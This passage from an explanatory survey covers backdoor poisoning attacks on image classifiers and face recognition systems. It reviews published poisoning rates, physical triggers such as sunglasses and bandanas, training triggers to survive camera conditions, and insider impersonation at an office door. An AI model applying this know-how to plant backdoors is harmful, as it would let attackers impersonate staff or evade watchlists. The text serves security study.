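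| Doan and colleagues, 170 people | about 485 | 1% | about 63% | success of 100% |
| Khaddaj and colleagues, ten classes | 750 | 1.5% | about 13% | accuracy falls from about 86% to 20% or 50% |
| Khaddaj and colleagues, ten classes | 2,500 | 5% | about 34% | accuracy falls from about 86% to 13% or 11% |

The rate in the third row is more than 150 times the rate in the first when measured against the whole set, but almost the same when measured against the target class. Chen and colleagues had so many people in their data that each had only about 470 pictures, so 57 poisoned ones made up a noticeable part of the target's class. They also drew 90 pictures of each person for every pass through the data, so roughly ten of the target's 90 would have shown the sunglasses. None of these studies tested whether the share within the target class determines the outcome, but that share makes 57 in 600,000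 less surprising.

An attack's success also depends on the trigger. Khaddaj and colleagues ran two dirty-label attacks at a 1.5% poisoning rate, and accuracy on triggered pictures fell to 19.9% in one but only 49.6% in the other. Complete success would leave about 10%, because a tenth of the test pictures belong to the target class. A trigger takes more poisoned examples if it is faint or has to work on a wide range of pictures. Chen and colleagues needed just five when the backdoor only had to respond to slightly noisy copies of a single photo, but used 115 for a pattern blended faintly over the whole image, with a success rate above 80%.

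The attack's success rate also depends on how the victim trains the network. In *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (AAAI 2026), Dao, Doan and Wong added 27 real photographs of cats with a tennis ball to an animal dataset under the label "koala", making up 0.23% of the training set. The trained network classified new photographs of cats with a tennis ball as koalas 89.9% of the time when the victim retrained only the last layer of a downloaded network, and 73.0% of the time when the victim retrained the whole network.

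Some of the variation in poisoning rates comes from researchers' choices. Doan and colleagues, for example, used 10% to stay consistent with other studies. A published rate therefore shows how much poisoning was enough for an attack, but the minimum may be much lower.

### Spare capacity

In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) asked when a backdoor is possible. Their answer depends on what they call memorisation capacity. Some of the classifiers a learner could end up with may agree with the correct classifier on ordinary data and still give arbitrary answers on inputs that ordinary data never contain. The memorisation capacity is the largest number of separate groups of such inputs that the learner can label in any way without changing its answers on ordinary data.

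They prove that, in their setting, a backdoor exists if this capacity is at least one for pictures with an allowed trigger, and none exists if it is zero. A capacity of $k$ allows $k$ backdoors at once, each with its own trigger.

The simplest case is a linear classifier with two classes. It multiplies each number in the input by a weight, adds up the results and answers according to the sign of the total, which one can write as $\langle w^*, x\rangle$. Suppose the inputs have $d$ numbers but ordinary data vary in only $s$ independent directions, with $s$ smaller than $d$. The attacker can choose a trigger $\eta$ that points in an unused direction, so that $\langle \eta, x\rangle = 0$ for every ordinary input. If $w^*$ uses only the ordinary directions, then $\langle w^*, \eta\rangle = 0$ as well. Now change the weights to $w = w^* + c\,\eta$. This gives

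$$\langle w, x\rangle = \langle w^*, x\rangle, \qquad \langle w, x + \eta\rangle = \langle w^*, x\rangle + c\,\|\eta\|^2.$$

The answers on ordinary inputs do not change. On triggered inputs the total rises by a fixed amount, like the 10 points in the example above, and a large enough $c$ overcomes every margin. Manoj and Blum show that the capacity in this case is at least $d - s$. When $d$ is much larger than $s$, a random pattern will very probably work as a trigger, so the attacker does not need to know what the training data look like.

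Their theory also supports counting poisoned pictures instead of measuring their share. The number that is enough for an attack grows in proportion to

$$\frac{\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{H}) + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor may fail, $\delta$ is the chance that the whole attack fails, and $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{H})$ is a standard measure of how complicated the learner's classifiers can be. The number of clean pictures does not appear, which agrees with the pattern that *ToxicTextCLIP* found in much larger datasets.

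The formula does not predict how many poisoned pictures an attack actually needs. For a network with millions of parameters, the VC term alone would require millions of poisoned pictures, but Chen and colleagues needed 57. The proofs also assume two classes, a learner that minimises its training error, and a trigger that does not change the correct answer. The last assumption suits a flag on a shirt, because the flag does not change who the wearer is.

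Manoj and Blum describe a case where a lack of spare capacity prevents backdoors. When a linear classifier's ordinary data fill the whole input space, any change to the classifier changes some ordinary answers. Photographs, however, occupy only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, and experiments that Manoj and Blum cite show that neural networks can even fit labels assigned at random. This spare capacity is also useful to honest developers. Some important features, such as a rare dog breed, appear in only a few training pictures, and a network that could not learn from so few examples would do worse on them.

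### Planted triggers and natural features

If a backdoor is just a feature a network learned from a small number of pictures, it is hard to say how it differs from the rare features the network is supposed to learn. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that the two can't be distinguished without further assumptions.

They support this with examples. In one, they pasted computer-generated hats onto cat pictures in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. Networks trained on the result were more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared on something else. Yet a dataset in which some cats wear hats is plausible, and all its labels are correct. In another example, nobody tampered with the data. ImageNet has a class for tennis balls, and adding a tennis ball to a picture of something else can make a network predict "tennis ball". They also cite earlier work on CIFAR-10, in which adding antlers to other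 pictures made networks more likely to predict "deer".

The tennis ball is the weakest of these cases because the picture does contain a tennis ball. The antlers are more convincing because a horse with antlers is still a horse.

Dao, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, accidentally found a natural trigger in face recognition while testing whether sunglasses could make a network mistake one volunteer for another. For one pair of people, this happened 26% of the time before the researchers had added any pictures with sunglasses to the training set. They suspect that the second person's ordinary eyeglasses looked enough like the sunglasses to cause the mistake. When they removed the training pictures that most resembled the trigger, the success rate dropped sharply.

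The argument by Khaddaj and colleagues concerns what someone can infer from the pictures and labels alone. Someone with other knowledge can do better. For example, a person who knows Ana would notice the wrong name on her photo. The cats with hats are labeled correctly, however, so checking their labels would not reveal a problem.

Any automatic method for finding poisoned pictures must therefore assume something about them. Manoj and Blum, for instance, prove that a learner can detect poisoning under certain conditions, including that it knows in advance which kinds of change could be triggers. Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset, meaning the one for which an extra training example changes the network's output most. They reason that if some natural feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger than the planted one, and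 a defender would have no reason to look for the planted one first.

### Poisoning with correct labels and real objects

An attacker who cannot change labels might add correctly labelled photographs of the target person wearing the trigger, but this usually fails. The network recognises the target from the face alone, so $p_t$ is already close to 1 and, by the slope formula, the push on the trigger's weight, $1 - p_t$, is close to zero. When Dao, Doan and Wong tried this in 2026 with sunglasses and with a fake beard, the success rate was 0%. In the 2024 study, it was also 0% for four of five pairs of people, but 81.5% for the pair with the eyeglasses.

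In the 2026 attack, the attacker instead makes faint changes to the pixels of a few pictures of the target class. The changes are computed so that training on these pictures has nearly the same effect as training on mislabelled photographs of the trigger. The altered pictures keep their correct labels and do not show the trigger. The training objective has the same two parts as before, but the second covers only one source class, such as one particular employee wearing sunglasses, so the backdoor is source-specific by design rather than input-agnostic.

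To test it, Dao and colleagues photographed ten volunteers with seven kinds of object, and cats with three. They added pictures of 90 public figures and 45 other animal species so that the networks had more classes to tell apart. The table gives attack success rates on photographs of the real objects after the victim retrained the whole network. Each attack used 26 to 30 poisoned pictures, less than 0.3% of the training set.

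| Object | Mislabelled photographs of the object | Mislabelled pictures with the object pasted in | Best clean-label variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 99.5% | 17.3% | 99.3% |
| Fake beard | 100% | 59.5% | 100% |
| Tennis ball | 73.0% | 26.6% | 75.3% |
| Phone | 56.4% | 1.2% | 61.5% |

The pasted-in objects did much worse than the photographed ones, which Dao and colleagues attribute to memorisation. A pasted image is identical in every poisoned picture, so the network can learn that exact pattern, which a real tennis ball in different light and at a different distance doesn't match. Photographs of the object vary as later photographs will, so the network has to learn more general features. Dao and colleagues believe that their altered pictures convey the same general features. When they amplified the pixel changes, the outlines of sunglasses and beards became visible.

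They also say that the clean-label attack beats mislabelling in the harder animal task. When the victim retrains the whole network, only one of their three clean-label variants does so, by 2.3 points for the tennis ball and 5.1 for the phone. They ran each attack three times, and that variant's results varied by nearly five points, so its lead could be chance. The gap is clearer when the victim retrains only the last layer, with all three variants beating mislabelling by 4 to 10 points. Even a tie would be remarkable, because a reviewer who checked every label in the clean-label attack would find nothing wrong.

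The attack is less practical than the table suggests. The test used all of the trigger photographs, including the half that the attacker had already used to compute the changes. The attacker also has to know the design of the victim's network. When the tennis-ball attack targeted a different design from the one the attacker had used, its success rate fell from 81–92% to below 3% for the three conventional designs. Computing the changes on four designs together restored the success rate, but the victim's design was one of the four.

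Success also depends heavily on who wears the trigger and who the target is. In the 2024 study, the sticker, which is the trigger most like a flag, worked 65.1% of the time for one pair of people and never for another. According to Dao and colleagues, this is because the trigger works better when it hides the features the network uses to recognise the wearer, and when it resembles something the target person already has.

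These backdoors can also be activated by the wrong person or object. The model classified other people wearing the same fake beard or sunglasses as the target in 12.5% and 13.9% of cases, respectively. Adding a penalty for such errors when computing the pixel changes cut these rates to 3.9% and 2.5% without reducing the success rate for the intended wearer. The penalty did little to stop look-alike objects from activating the backdoor. A different fake beard on the intended wearer still activated it about half the time, although similar sunglasses did so in fewer than 1% of cases.

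Dao and colleagues conclude that an input-agnostic backdoor with a physical trigger is of little use, because ordinary people wearing the object would accidentally set it off and report the fault. The strength of this argument depends on how common the object is. If the trigger were sunglasses, a camera at an office entrance would soon misidentify staff who wore them, but a particular flag sticker might never be worn by anyone except the attacker.

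## When the trigger is a real object in front of a camera

An attacker who wears a trigger chooses the object, but not exactly how it looks in the image. When she stands twice as far away, a sticker that was 40 pixels wide shrinks to 20 and covers a quarter as many pixels. When she turns her head 60 degrees to the side, a flat sticker looks half as wide. Lighting changes its colours, and hair or a hand can cover part of it. The camera adds blur when something moves, noise from the sensor, and compression when it saves the file. Face recognition systems then usually crop and straighten the face before the network classifies it. This undoes some of the effects of distance and tilt, but it cannot restore lost detail, and it may crop out a sticker on a shirt.

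A digital trigger, such as the flags Doan and colleagues stamped onto image files, avoids most of this because software can put the same pixels in the same place every time.

### Success as an average over camera conditions

Let $\theta$ stand for one set of conditions, such as "two metres away, in shade, head turned slightly left", and let $T_\theta$ be what those conditions do to the picture. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, measure how often an attack still succeeds after such a change. Averaging their measure over all the conditions a camera meets gives

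$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{camera}} = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\Big[\Pr\big[f(T_\theta(A(x))) = t \,\big|\, y \neq t\big]\Big].$$

The condition $y \neq t$ leaves out test pictures that already show the target.

A physical trigger's measured success rate depends on the mix of conditions in the test pictures. Suppose a trigger works on every picture taken in good light and on 10% of those taken in poor light. Its success rate would be 100% in a bright laboratory and 55% at an entrance where half the pictures are dark. The average can also understate the danger, since an attacker who can step up to the camera again may need the trigger to work only once.

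In the earlier model of class scores, the trigger adds $\Delta$ points to the target's score, and the backdoor works when $\Delta$ exceeds the margin $m$. The camera changes both numbers, so the condition becomes $\Delta(x, \theta) > m(x, \theta)$. Blur may weaken the trigger, but it also lowers the margin by making the face harder to recognise, so a bad picture does not necessarily favour the defender.

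### Seven objects on ten faces

In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020), Wenger, Passanati and colleagues tested real objects as triggers on ten volunteers. They took 3,205 photographs with a phone, indoors and outdoors. The volunteer wore no trigger in 535 photographs, and in the other 2,670 wore one of seven objects: coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, white tape, a bandana, clip-on earrings, or one of two temporary face tattoos.

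The attack was input-agnostic and used mislabelled training photographs. The researchers took three networks that already recognised faces and retrained the last layers of each to tell the ten volunteers apart. In the main comparison, 25% of the training photographs showed someone wearing the object and were labelled with the target person's name. The researchers repeated each attack with every volunteer as the target and averaged the results. The table gives the attack success rate, with clean accuracy in brackets.

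| Object | VGG16 | ResNet50 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 100% (98%) | 98% (90%) | 96% (90%) |
| Sunglasses | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) | 94% (99%) |
| Tattoo, outline | 99% (99%) | 99% (90%) | 95% (92%) |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99% (99%) | 99% (90%) | 95% (93%) |
| White tape | 98% (98%) | 95% (97%) | 81% (94%) |
| Bandana | 98% (100%) | 99% (100%) | 98% (94%) |
| Earrings | 69% (92%) | 58% (89%) | 85% (63%) |

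Networks without a backdoor had a clean accuracy of 99 to 100%. They assigned about 10% of the pictures with triggers to the target, as expected when one person in ten is the target.

Six of the seven objects worked well, though white tape had a success rate of only 81% on DenseNet. Wenger and colleagues call the effect on clean accuracy negligible, which is fair for VGG16 but not for the other two networks. The dots and both tattoos lowered it by about nine points on ResNet50, and every object except the sunglasses lowered it by at least six on DenseNet. A customer who could compare these networks with a clean model would have had reason to reject several of them. Only the sunglasses combined a high success rate with little loss of clean accuracy on all three networks.

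A poisoning rate of 25% is also high. The training set had roughly 430 photographs without a trigger, so the attacker had to add about 143 with one. Poisoned photographs then made up more than three-quarters of those labelled with the target's name. On VGG16, the attack's success rate rose quickly with the poisoning rate and levelled off at 98% or more, and the researchers conclude that an attacker has to poison 15 to 25% of the data. The test was also small, with clean accuracy measured on about 107 photographs, so one mistake lowers that accuracy by nearly a percentage point.

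They then tested a weaker attacker who controls the pictures of only some people. They mixed their ten volunteers with 65 public figures from an existing dataset and chose the target from among the public figures. They poisoned a quarter of the volunteers' pictures, and the attacker could not alter the rest of the data. On VGG16, the sunglasses succeeded 100% of the time, the filled-in tattoo 99%, the bandana 98% and the outlined tattoo 97%. The dots fell to 85% and the tape to 68%. The attacker therefore doesn't need to control everyone's pictures. But only the ten volunteers had posed with the objects, so the experiment could not show whether sunglasses would also work on one of the 65 public figures.

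*Supplementary Materials for “Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World”* adds a test with up to 500 people, in which attacks using sunglasses or a bandana as the trigger still succeeded more than 95% of the time.

### Blur, compression, noise and video

Wenger and colleagues imitated a poor camera by blurring the test photographs, compressing them and adding random noise, each at increasing strength. They left the training photographs unchanged. The sunglasses and the bandana, the largest objects, kept a high attack success rate even when the damage noticeably reduced clean accuracy. For some of the smaller objects, attack success and clean accuracy fell together.

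One would expect this if blur lowers the margin faster than it weakens a large trigger. Dark lenses across the eyes survive blurring better than the fine details that distinguish one face from another. A cheap or badly focused camera therefore makes the system less accurate and offers no protection against a large trigger.

However, the test changed only the image files, not the scene, and the researchers had drawn the training and test photographs of each object at random from the same collection, so backgrounds, lighting and poses probably recurred. To get further from the training data, they used a different phone to film volunteers wearing the bandana in a new setting, then took stills of the faces from the video. The attack succeeded on 95% of the stills. This is good evidence that the attack works in new conditions, but only for one large object worn by people the network had learned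 to recognise.

The researchers also stuck a yellow smiley on nine kinds of everyday object, such as mugs and backpacks. Both the success rate and clean accuracy settled at around 90% once the poisoning rate passed 5 to 10%. However, the clean pictures came from ImageNet, while the researchers took the pictures with the sticker in their own surroundings. The network could have learned to recognise both the surroundings and the sticker, so the success rate may overstate the sticker's effect.

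### Why the earrings failed

Raising the poisoning rate did not make the earrings a reliable trigger. At a rate of 40%, their attack success rate on VGG16 was only 80%, and clean accuracy had dropped to 75%. The earrings' small size cannot be the reason, because the tattoos were about as small and worked almost every time.

Wenger and colleagues looked at class activation maps, which mark the regions of an image that contribute most to the network's output. Even in the network with the earring backdoor, those regions were on the face, whether or not the person wore earrings. A network built to recognise faces gives little weight to objects beside the face.

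To separate the effect of the object from the effect of its position, they edited the images to move the earring to different places and trained new networks for each position. The attack succeeded 98 to 100% of the time on all three networks when the earring was in the middle of the face, and less often as it moved away from the centre. They also moved the sunglasses and the bandana down to the neck and trained again. The results are below, with clean accuracy again in brackets.

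| Network and object | On the face | At the neck |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, sunglasses | 99% (100%) | 81% (90%) |
| VGG16, bandana | 98% (100%) | 72% (93%) |
| ResNet50, sunglasses | 100% (100%) | 73% (78%) |
| ResNet50, bandana | 99% (100%) | 88% (66%) |
| DenseNet, sunglasses | 95% (98%) | 100% (82%) |
| DenseNet, bandana | 98% (94%) | 95% (64%) |

The researchers conclude that triggers fail when they are not on the face, whatever the object. That matches the results on VGG16 and ResNet50, but on DenseNet the attack success rate barely changed, and for the sunglasses it rose. Clean accuracy fell on every network, by between 7 and more than 30 percentage points.

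They attribute the loss to the network barely detecting the trigger and therefore associating the wrong labels with something else. At a 25% poisoning rate, about a quarter of each person's training photographs carry the target's name. A network that detects the sunglasses can associate that name with them. Otherwise, it is trained on ordinary faces with contradictory names, and it learns to associate some of their features with the target. The supplement supports this explanation by showing that most errors on clean pictures were misclassifications as the target.

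This bias also inflates the success rates, since some people would have been classified as the target without any trigger. It cannot explain all of DenseNet's 95% success rate with the bandana at the neck, because at most 36% of the clean pictures were misclassified. DenseNet must have responded to something that the photographs with the trigger had in common.

In 2024, Dao and colleagues also found earrings weak, using different volunteers and a clean-label attack. Earrings had success rates of 10.8% and 1.6% on two pairs of people, and a headband had 8.3% and 0%. A fake beard reached 71.1% and 97.8% on the same pairs. A flag on a shirt is farther from the centre of the face than an earring, so it looks like a poor trigger against a face recogniser, even if the crop includes it.

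### Pasting the object into the training pictures

Photographing people with an object takes time and their cooperation, so Wenger and colleagues tested whether an attacker could use edited pictures instead. They photographed the sunglasses and the bandana against a blank background, cut them out, and pasted them onto clean pictures of the volunteers. Networks trained on these edited pictures responded to people wearing the real objects about as often as they did to new edited pictures.

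In the 2026 experiments by Dao, Doan and Wong, by contrast, pasted objects did far worse than photographed ones. The studies likely disagree partly because Wenger and colleagues used poisoning rates of up to 40%, while the later study stayed below 0.3%. Another likely reason is that Wenger and colleagues randomly flipped, rotated and shifted all their training pictures. Developers routinely do this to get more out of a small dataset, and here it would have kept the network from learning the pasted object as one fixed pattern. An attacker who can add only a few pictures therefore can't count on pasting.

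### How far a trigger can shift or change

The earliest backdoor experiments used a trigger that never varied, and such triggers are fragile. In *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021) put a small black and grey square in one corner of 32-pixel-wide pictures. The attack succeeded every time when the square stayed there, but success fell below 50% when they moved it by two or three pixels. Darkening the grey pixels also cut the success rate sharply, while brightening them had little effect.

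In *Trembling triggers*, Pasquini and Böhme (2020) ran a broader set of tests on a face network that could identify 2,622 people. Other researchers had planted the backdoor and computed its trigger, a patterned square, to suit that network. With the square unchanged, the attack succeeded on 89% of pictures. The success rate generally fell as Pasquini and Böhme rotated, skewed, shrank or covered the square more. Shrinking the square lowered the rate much more than enlarging it. Covering the inner part or the upper left lowered the rate more than covering the same number of pixels elsewhere, so the network relied on some parts of the pattern more than others. Sharpening had almost no effect, and JPEG compression typically changed the success rate by less than a percentage point, which agrees with the compression test of Wenger and colleagues.

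They found that no change too small for a person to see pushed the success rate below half. This doesn't contradict Li and colleagues, because a shift of three pixels in a 32-pixel picture is large enough that anyone would notice it on a face.

Their attack did better on pictures in which the square did not touch the face at all. The apparent conflict with the earring experiments arises because most of these pictures had small faces and the margin on them was already low, so a weaker effect from the trigger was enough to change the prediction. The original network recognised only 54% of them, compared with 97 to 98% of the others, and the backdoored network assigned 32% of them to the target even without the square. In another of their tests, moving the square toward the centre of the picture raised the success rate.

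A backdoor's success rate can be misleading unless it is compared with the rate when the trigger is hidden. When Pasquini and Böhme attacked an age-guessing network, the success rate never fell below 40%, even with the trigger completely covered. The original network got only about 55% of ages right, and after the poisoning nearly all its wrong guesses were the target class, so they counted as successes.

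They also printed the square and had eight volunteers hold it beside their faces at a webcam. The printed square succeeded about as often as the digital one did after the same shift, rotation or change of size, though the network was less confident. A red frame on the screen showed the volunteers where to hold it, so the test covers printing and lighting better than careless placement. The network had not been trained on the volunteers' faces, which probably made the attack easier, since the digital trigger had succeeded almost every time on pictures of people outside the training data.

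### Training for changing conditions

An attacker can prepare the backdoor for the camera by varying the trigger during training. In the formulation of Li and colleagues, training minimises the average loss over many transformations of the poisoned pictures,

$$\min_{\Theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,z)}\,\mathcal{L}\big(F_{\Theta}(x), z\big)\Big],$$

where the inner average runs over clean pictures with their labels and over poisoned pictures that $T_\theta$ has changed. Brown and colleagues used a similar average to compute their printed patch. The network can no longer get by with a rule about particular pixels, because the trigger keeps moving.

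Li and colleagues shrank each test picture slightly and placed it at a random position on a black background. The ordinary attack then succeeded less than 2% of the time, while the version trained on moving triggers succeeded 100% of the time. They also printed a few pictures and photographed them from near and far. The version trained on moving triggers worked on all of them, while the ordinary one failed.

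Xue, He and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Backdoor Attacks against Deep Neural Networks in Real Physical World*, tested physical triggers on a network trained to recognize 100 people from YouTube videos. The attacker wore a black square, a black triangle or black-framed glasses. During training, they randomly changed the size, viewing angle, rotation and brightness of the poisoned pictures and added noise. They then photographed the attacker in a simple scene, facing the camera at a suitable distance, and in complex scenes where these conditions varied. The table gives average success rates.

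| Trigger | Simple scene, ordinary training | Simple scene, varied training | Complex scenes, ordinary training | Complex scenes, varied training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square on the forehead | 91% | 99% | 5% | 78% |
| Square on the chin | 87% | 97% | 10% | 75% |
| Triangle | 96% | 97% | 11% | 82% |
| Glasses | 96% | 100% | 9% | 79% |

With ordinary training, the backdoor worked well in the simple scene but rarely worked in the complex ones, and adding more poisoned pictures did not help much. With 50 poisoned pictures, the forehead square had a success rate of 100% in the simple scene and 15% in the complex scenes, compared with 90% in the complex scenes after varied training.

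Xue and colleagues criticise the experiments of Wenger and colleagues for staying close to the simple scene, with people facing the camera from a suitable distance. The criticism is fair for extreme angles and distances. But the flips, rotations and shifts that Wenger and colleagues applied to their training pictures are a mild form of the same varied training, which may be one reason their bandana trigger also worked on video. The fragile triggers also give defenders little reassurance, because a victim who varies her training pictures to improve accuracy may unknowingly strengthen the backdoor.

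The poisoning rate in this study, 0.5%, is far more realistic than 25%, although the 50 poisoned pictures made up a third of all those labelled as the target. The evidence is weaker in other respects. Each test used only 20 photographs, so a single photograph changes the success rate by five percentage points, and results in the complex scenes after varied training ranged from 60% to 95% depending on the target. The success rates also combine the difficult conditions, so we can't tell whether distance, angle or light lowered them most. The attacker also changed the pictures anew in every round of training, which a dishonest contractor could do but an employee who only adds pictures could not.

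### Bystanders who set off the backdoor

Training a network to recognize a trigger from many angles and in different light may also make it respond to objects that merely resemble the trigger. Wenger and colleagues photographed their volunteers in 26 other accessories, including hats, scarves, masks, headbands and jewellery. They report in the supplementary materials that more than half of these accessories set off the bandana backdoor over 50% of the time, and that headbands and hats were among the most likely to do so.

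If 1,000 people a day pass a face recognition camera, 2% of them wear a hat or headband, and half of those set off the backdoor, the system gives ten people a day the same wrong name. An operator would probably notice the repeated name long before suspecting any single error.

The sunglasses backdoor was much more selective. The 26 accessories set it off 20% of the time on average, and only one of 15 other pairs of sunglasses ever did. This was because three of the ten volunteers happened to wear eyeglasses in their ordinary photographs, so the network learned that glasses alone don't make someone the target. When the researchers removed those three people from the dataset and trained again, all 15 pairs set off the backdoor every time.

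The slope formula for the trigger's weight $w$ explains this. A poisoned picture pushes $w$ up. A correctly labelled picture of somebody else in glasses has a trigger feature $\tau(x)$ above zero and a label other than $t$, so its positive slope, $\tau(x)\,p_t$, pushes $w$ down. The network can fit both kinds of picture only by learning a feature that separates the trigger sunglasses from other glasses. Adding correctly labelled photographs of people in five other bandanas likewise greatly reduced the bandana backdoor's false alarms, but did not eliminate them.

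A ten-person dataset may exaggerate how often common objects set off the backdoor by accident, because a large face collection contains many correctly labelled pictures of people in glasses and hats. Those pictures give the network a reason to learn the trigger's exact design, without extra work by the attacker. The larger dataset of Dao and colleagues does not settle the question, because its 21,238 face pictures also show only ten volunteers. If the trigger is an unusual object, few people in the training data wear one, so the network has less reason to learn the exact design, but fewer bystanders will be wearing something similar.

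### Objects that are already in the dataset

All these experiments needed someone to pose with the trigger. In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) looked for images in public datasets that already contain an object usable as a trigger. An attacker who can only change labels could then plant a backdoor by relabelling those images. This removes the main obstacle for the dishonest crowdworker described earlier.

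Possible triggers can be found in an existing image collection by representing it as a network of objects, with a link between two objects that often appear in the same picture. A good trigger has strong links to many classes, because it then appears in enough pictures of each. The classes should rarely appear together, or the model may associate one of them, instead of the trigger, with the target. This method found jeans, chain-link fences and doormats in ImageNet, and wheels, jeans and chairs in Open Images, another large collection. Jeans, for example, appear in pictures of guitars, motorcycles, umbrellas and skateboards.

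The researchers then trained networks on ten classes at a time, with 20% of the pictures relabelled as the target. On Open Images, the three best triggers succeeded 68% of the time on average, and clean accuracy fell from 79% without a backdoor to 72%. On ImageNet, success averaged 58% and clean accuracy fell from 81% to 70%. A customer could notice the seven-point loss on Open Images, though Wenger and colleagues describe it as small. The triggers were also much less effective than sunglasses on a face. Jeans, for example, vary in colour, cut and position, and may be half hidden behind a motorcycle, so the network has a harder pattern to learn.

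They excluded triggers such as hands, eyes and people, because these appear in pictures by accident and would set off the backdoor. Jeans and chairs have the same drawback to a lesser degree, and it makes the customer's accuracy test more likely to expose the backdoor. The clean accuracies above were measured only on pictures without the trigger, but a customer's own pictures of motorcycles and guitars would include some with jeans. If a tenth of them contained jeans, a trigger that worked 68% of the time would lower her measured accuracy by roughly another five points, and the model would assign all the pictures misclassified this way to the same class.

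## Impersonation in face recognition systems

A face recognition system with an input-agnostic backdoor identifies anyone wearing the trigger as the same person, chosen by the attacker. Chen and colleagues give the example of a company that replaces its staff badges with a camera at the door. If the target is an employee who is allowed into most rooms, anyone wearing the trigger can enter those rooms too. The entry log will show the employee's name, so she is likely to be the first suspect if something goes missing.

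The same backdoor can also hide someone from a system that checks passers-by against a list of wanted people. The system identifies a wanted person who wears the trigger as the target, so it raises no alarm if the target isn't on the list. *Facial Misrecognition Systems* (2023) describes a related attack that edits a face network's weights so that it makes mistakes only on specific people, whose own faces serve as the trigger.

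### Poisoning a face classifier from the inside

Chen and colleagues assumed an attacker, such as an insider, who can add a few pictures to the training data but knows neither the rest of that data nor the network's design. They tried two kinds of trigger on their collection of about 600,000 face pictures.

One trigger was a single photograph. The attacker added five slightly noisy copies of it to the training data, labelled with the target's name. In all ten repetitions, the network identified the photograph and 20 new noisy copies as the target, and clean accuracy stayed within about a third of a percentage point of the 97.83% reached without poisoning. This backdoor is not input-agnostic, because it responds to only one picture. The test also covered only small changes to that picture. The noise changed each pixel value by at most 5 on a scale from 0 to 255, and a second photograph of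 the same person at the camera would differ far more than that.

The other kind of trigger was a pattern that should work on any face, such as a pair of glasses. This is the attack described earlier, in which 57 poisoned pictures with purple sunglasses gave a success rate above 90%. Chen and colleagues counted a success only if the network gave the target a probability above 85%, since a security system would normally reject a less certain answer. In the earlier model of class scores, with one serious rival to the target, the trigger must then exceed the margin by a further

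$$\ln\frac{0.85}{0.15} \approx 1.7 \text{ points.}$$

A confidence threshold of this kind stops only triggers that barely win.

The choice of glasses mattered more when the attacker tried to hide them in the training pictures. Chen and colleagues blended the glasses into those pictures at 20% opacity, so that a reviewer would hardly notice them, and used them at full opacity in the test. With 57 poisoned pictures, the purple sunglasses still succeeded more than 90% of the time, but large black-framed glasses succeeded only 7.25% of the time. The black frames needed about ten times as many poisoned pictures to match the sunglasses, perhaps because they cover less of the area around the eyes.

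### Real sunglasses and reading glasses

For their physical tests, Chen and colleagues took 50 photographs, showing each of five friends from five angles in a pair of black sunglasses and a pair of red-framed reading glasses. To test one friend, they poisoned the training data with the 20 photographs of the other four friends in the same glasses, plus up to 180 pictures with the glasses edited in. The training data therefore included no pictures of the person being tested, unlike in most of the tests by Wenger and colleagues.

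With 40 poisoned pictures, the sunglasses worked in all five photographs of two of the friends. For the other three, even 200 poisoned pictures did not bring the success rate to 100%. The reading glasses were less effective. With 80 poisoned pictures, their success rate was at least 20%, or one photograph in five, for every friend. Chen and colleagues conclude that the glasses work from at least one angle for each person, but one photograph per person is weak evidence for this.

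Wearing the wrong pair of glasses never activated the backdoor. This fits the earlier suggestion that the network learns the trigger's exact design from a large collection of faces.

Chen and colleagues also took a network that other researchers had trained on clean faces and retrained only its last layer on the poisoned data. The attack with edited-in purple sunglasses needed 230 poisoned pictures, instead of 57, to pass a 90% success rate. Attacks with real glasses were no harder than before, and for one friend the reading glasses reached 100% with 20 poisoned pictures. Starting from a clean network is therefore poor protection if the last layer learns from poisoned pictures.

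### From a list of names to a comparison of faces

All these networks choose from a fixed list of people, so the developer has to retrain them whenever somebody joins. Most current systems avoid this by comparing embeddings. A network called a feature extractor turns each face into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, often 512. Training makes the embeddings similar for photographs of the same person and different for photographs of different people. The people who later use the system need not appear in the training data.

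A new user first enrols, which means that the system stores the embedding of a photograph of her. At a later login, it goes through several steps:

1. A detector finds the face in the camera picture and marks points such as the eyes.
2. An aligner rotates and scales the face so that the eyes are always in the same place.
3. A liveness check, or antispoofer, decides whether the camera sees a living person or a printed photograph or screen.
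4. The extractor $g$ computes the embedding of the aligned face.
5. A matcher compares it with a stored embedding and accepts if the distance is small enough.

With $x$ for the new picture, $x_e$ for the enrolled one and $r$ for the threshold, the last step accepts when

$$d\big(g(x),\, g(x_e)\big) \le r.$$

In verification, the user says who she is and the system compares her face with only that person's record. In identification, the system searches all the records for a match.

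The fixed-class attack fails at the matcher. Suppose an attacker poisons the extractor's training data by labelling everyone who wears a flag as some public figure. Training then gives all flag wearers roughly the same embedding, so $g(A(x)) \approx c$ for every face $x$. But the company has no record of the public figure, and its employees' embeddings lie far from $c$, so the matcher finds no match and the door stays locked.

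An insider can solve this problem for the attacker by enrolling while wearing the trigger. His stored embedding is then also close to $c$, so anyone wearing the trigger matches his record. Researchers call this an all-to-one attack. It is still input-agnostic, but the target is now an accomplice rather than an employee of the attacker's choice.

An attacker who trains the extractor and has photographs of a particular employee might not need the accomplice. The attacker could train it to map faces with the trigger directly to that employee's embedding, much as Yao and colleagues' latent backdoor did with a target's internal representation in a classifier.

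### Planting a backdoor in an extractor

*Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems* (Voth, Dane and colleagues, 2025) found that attacks designed for a fixed list of people perform poorly when the system has to compare people who were not in the training data. The poisoned networks also became bad at recognising faces without a trigger, which made them unlikely to be deployed. Voth and colleagues overcame this with a new training loss, which only an attacker who controls the training could use.

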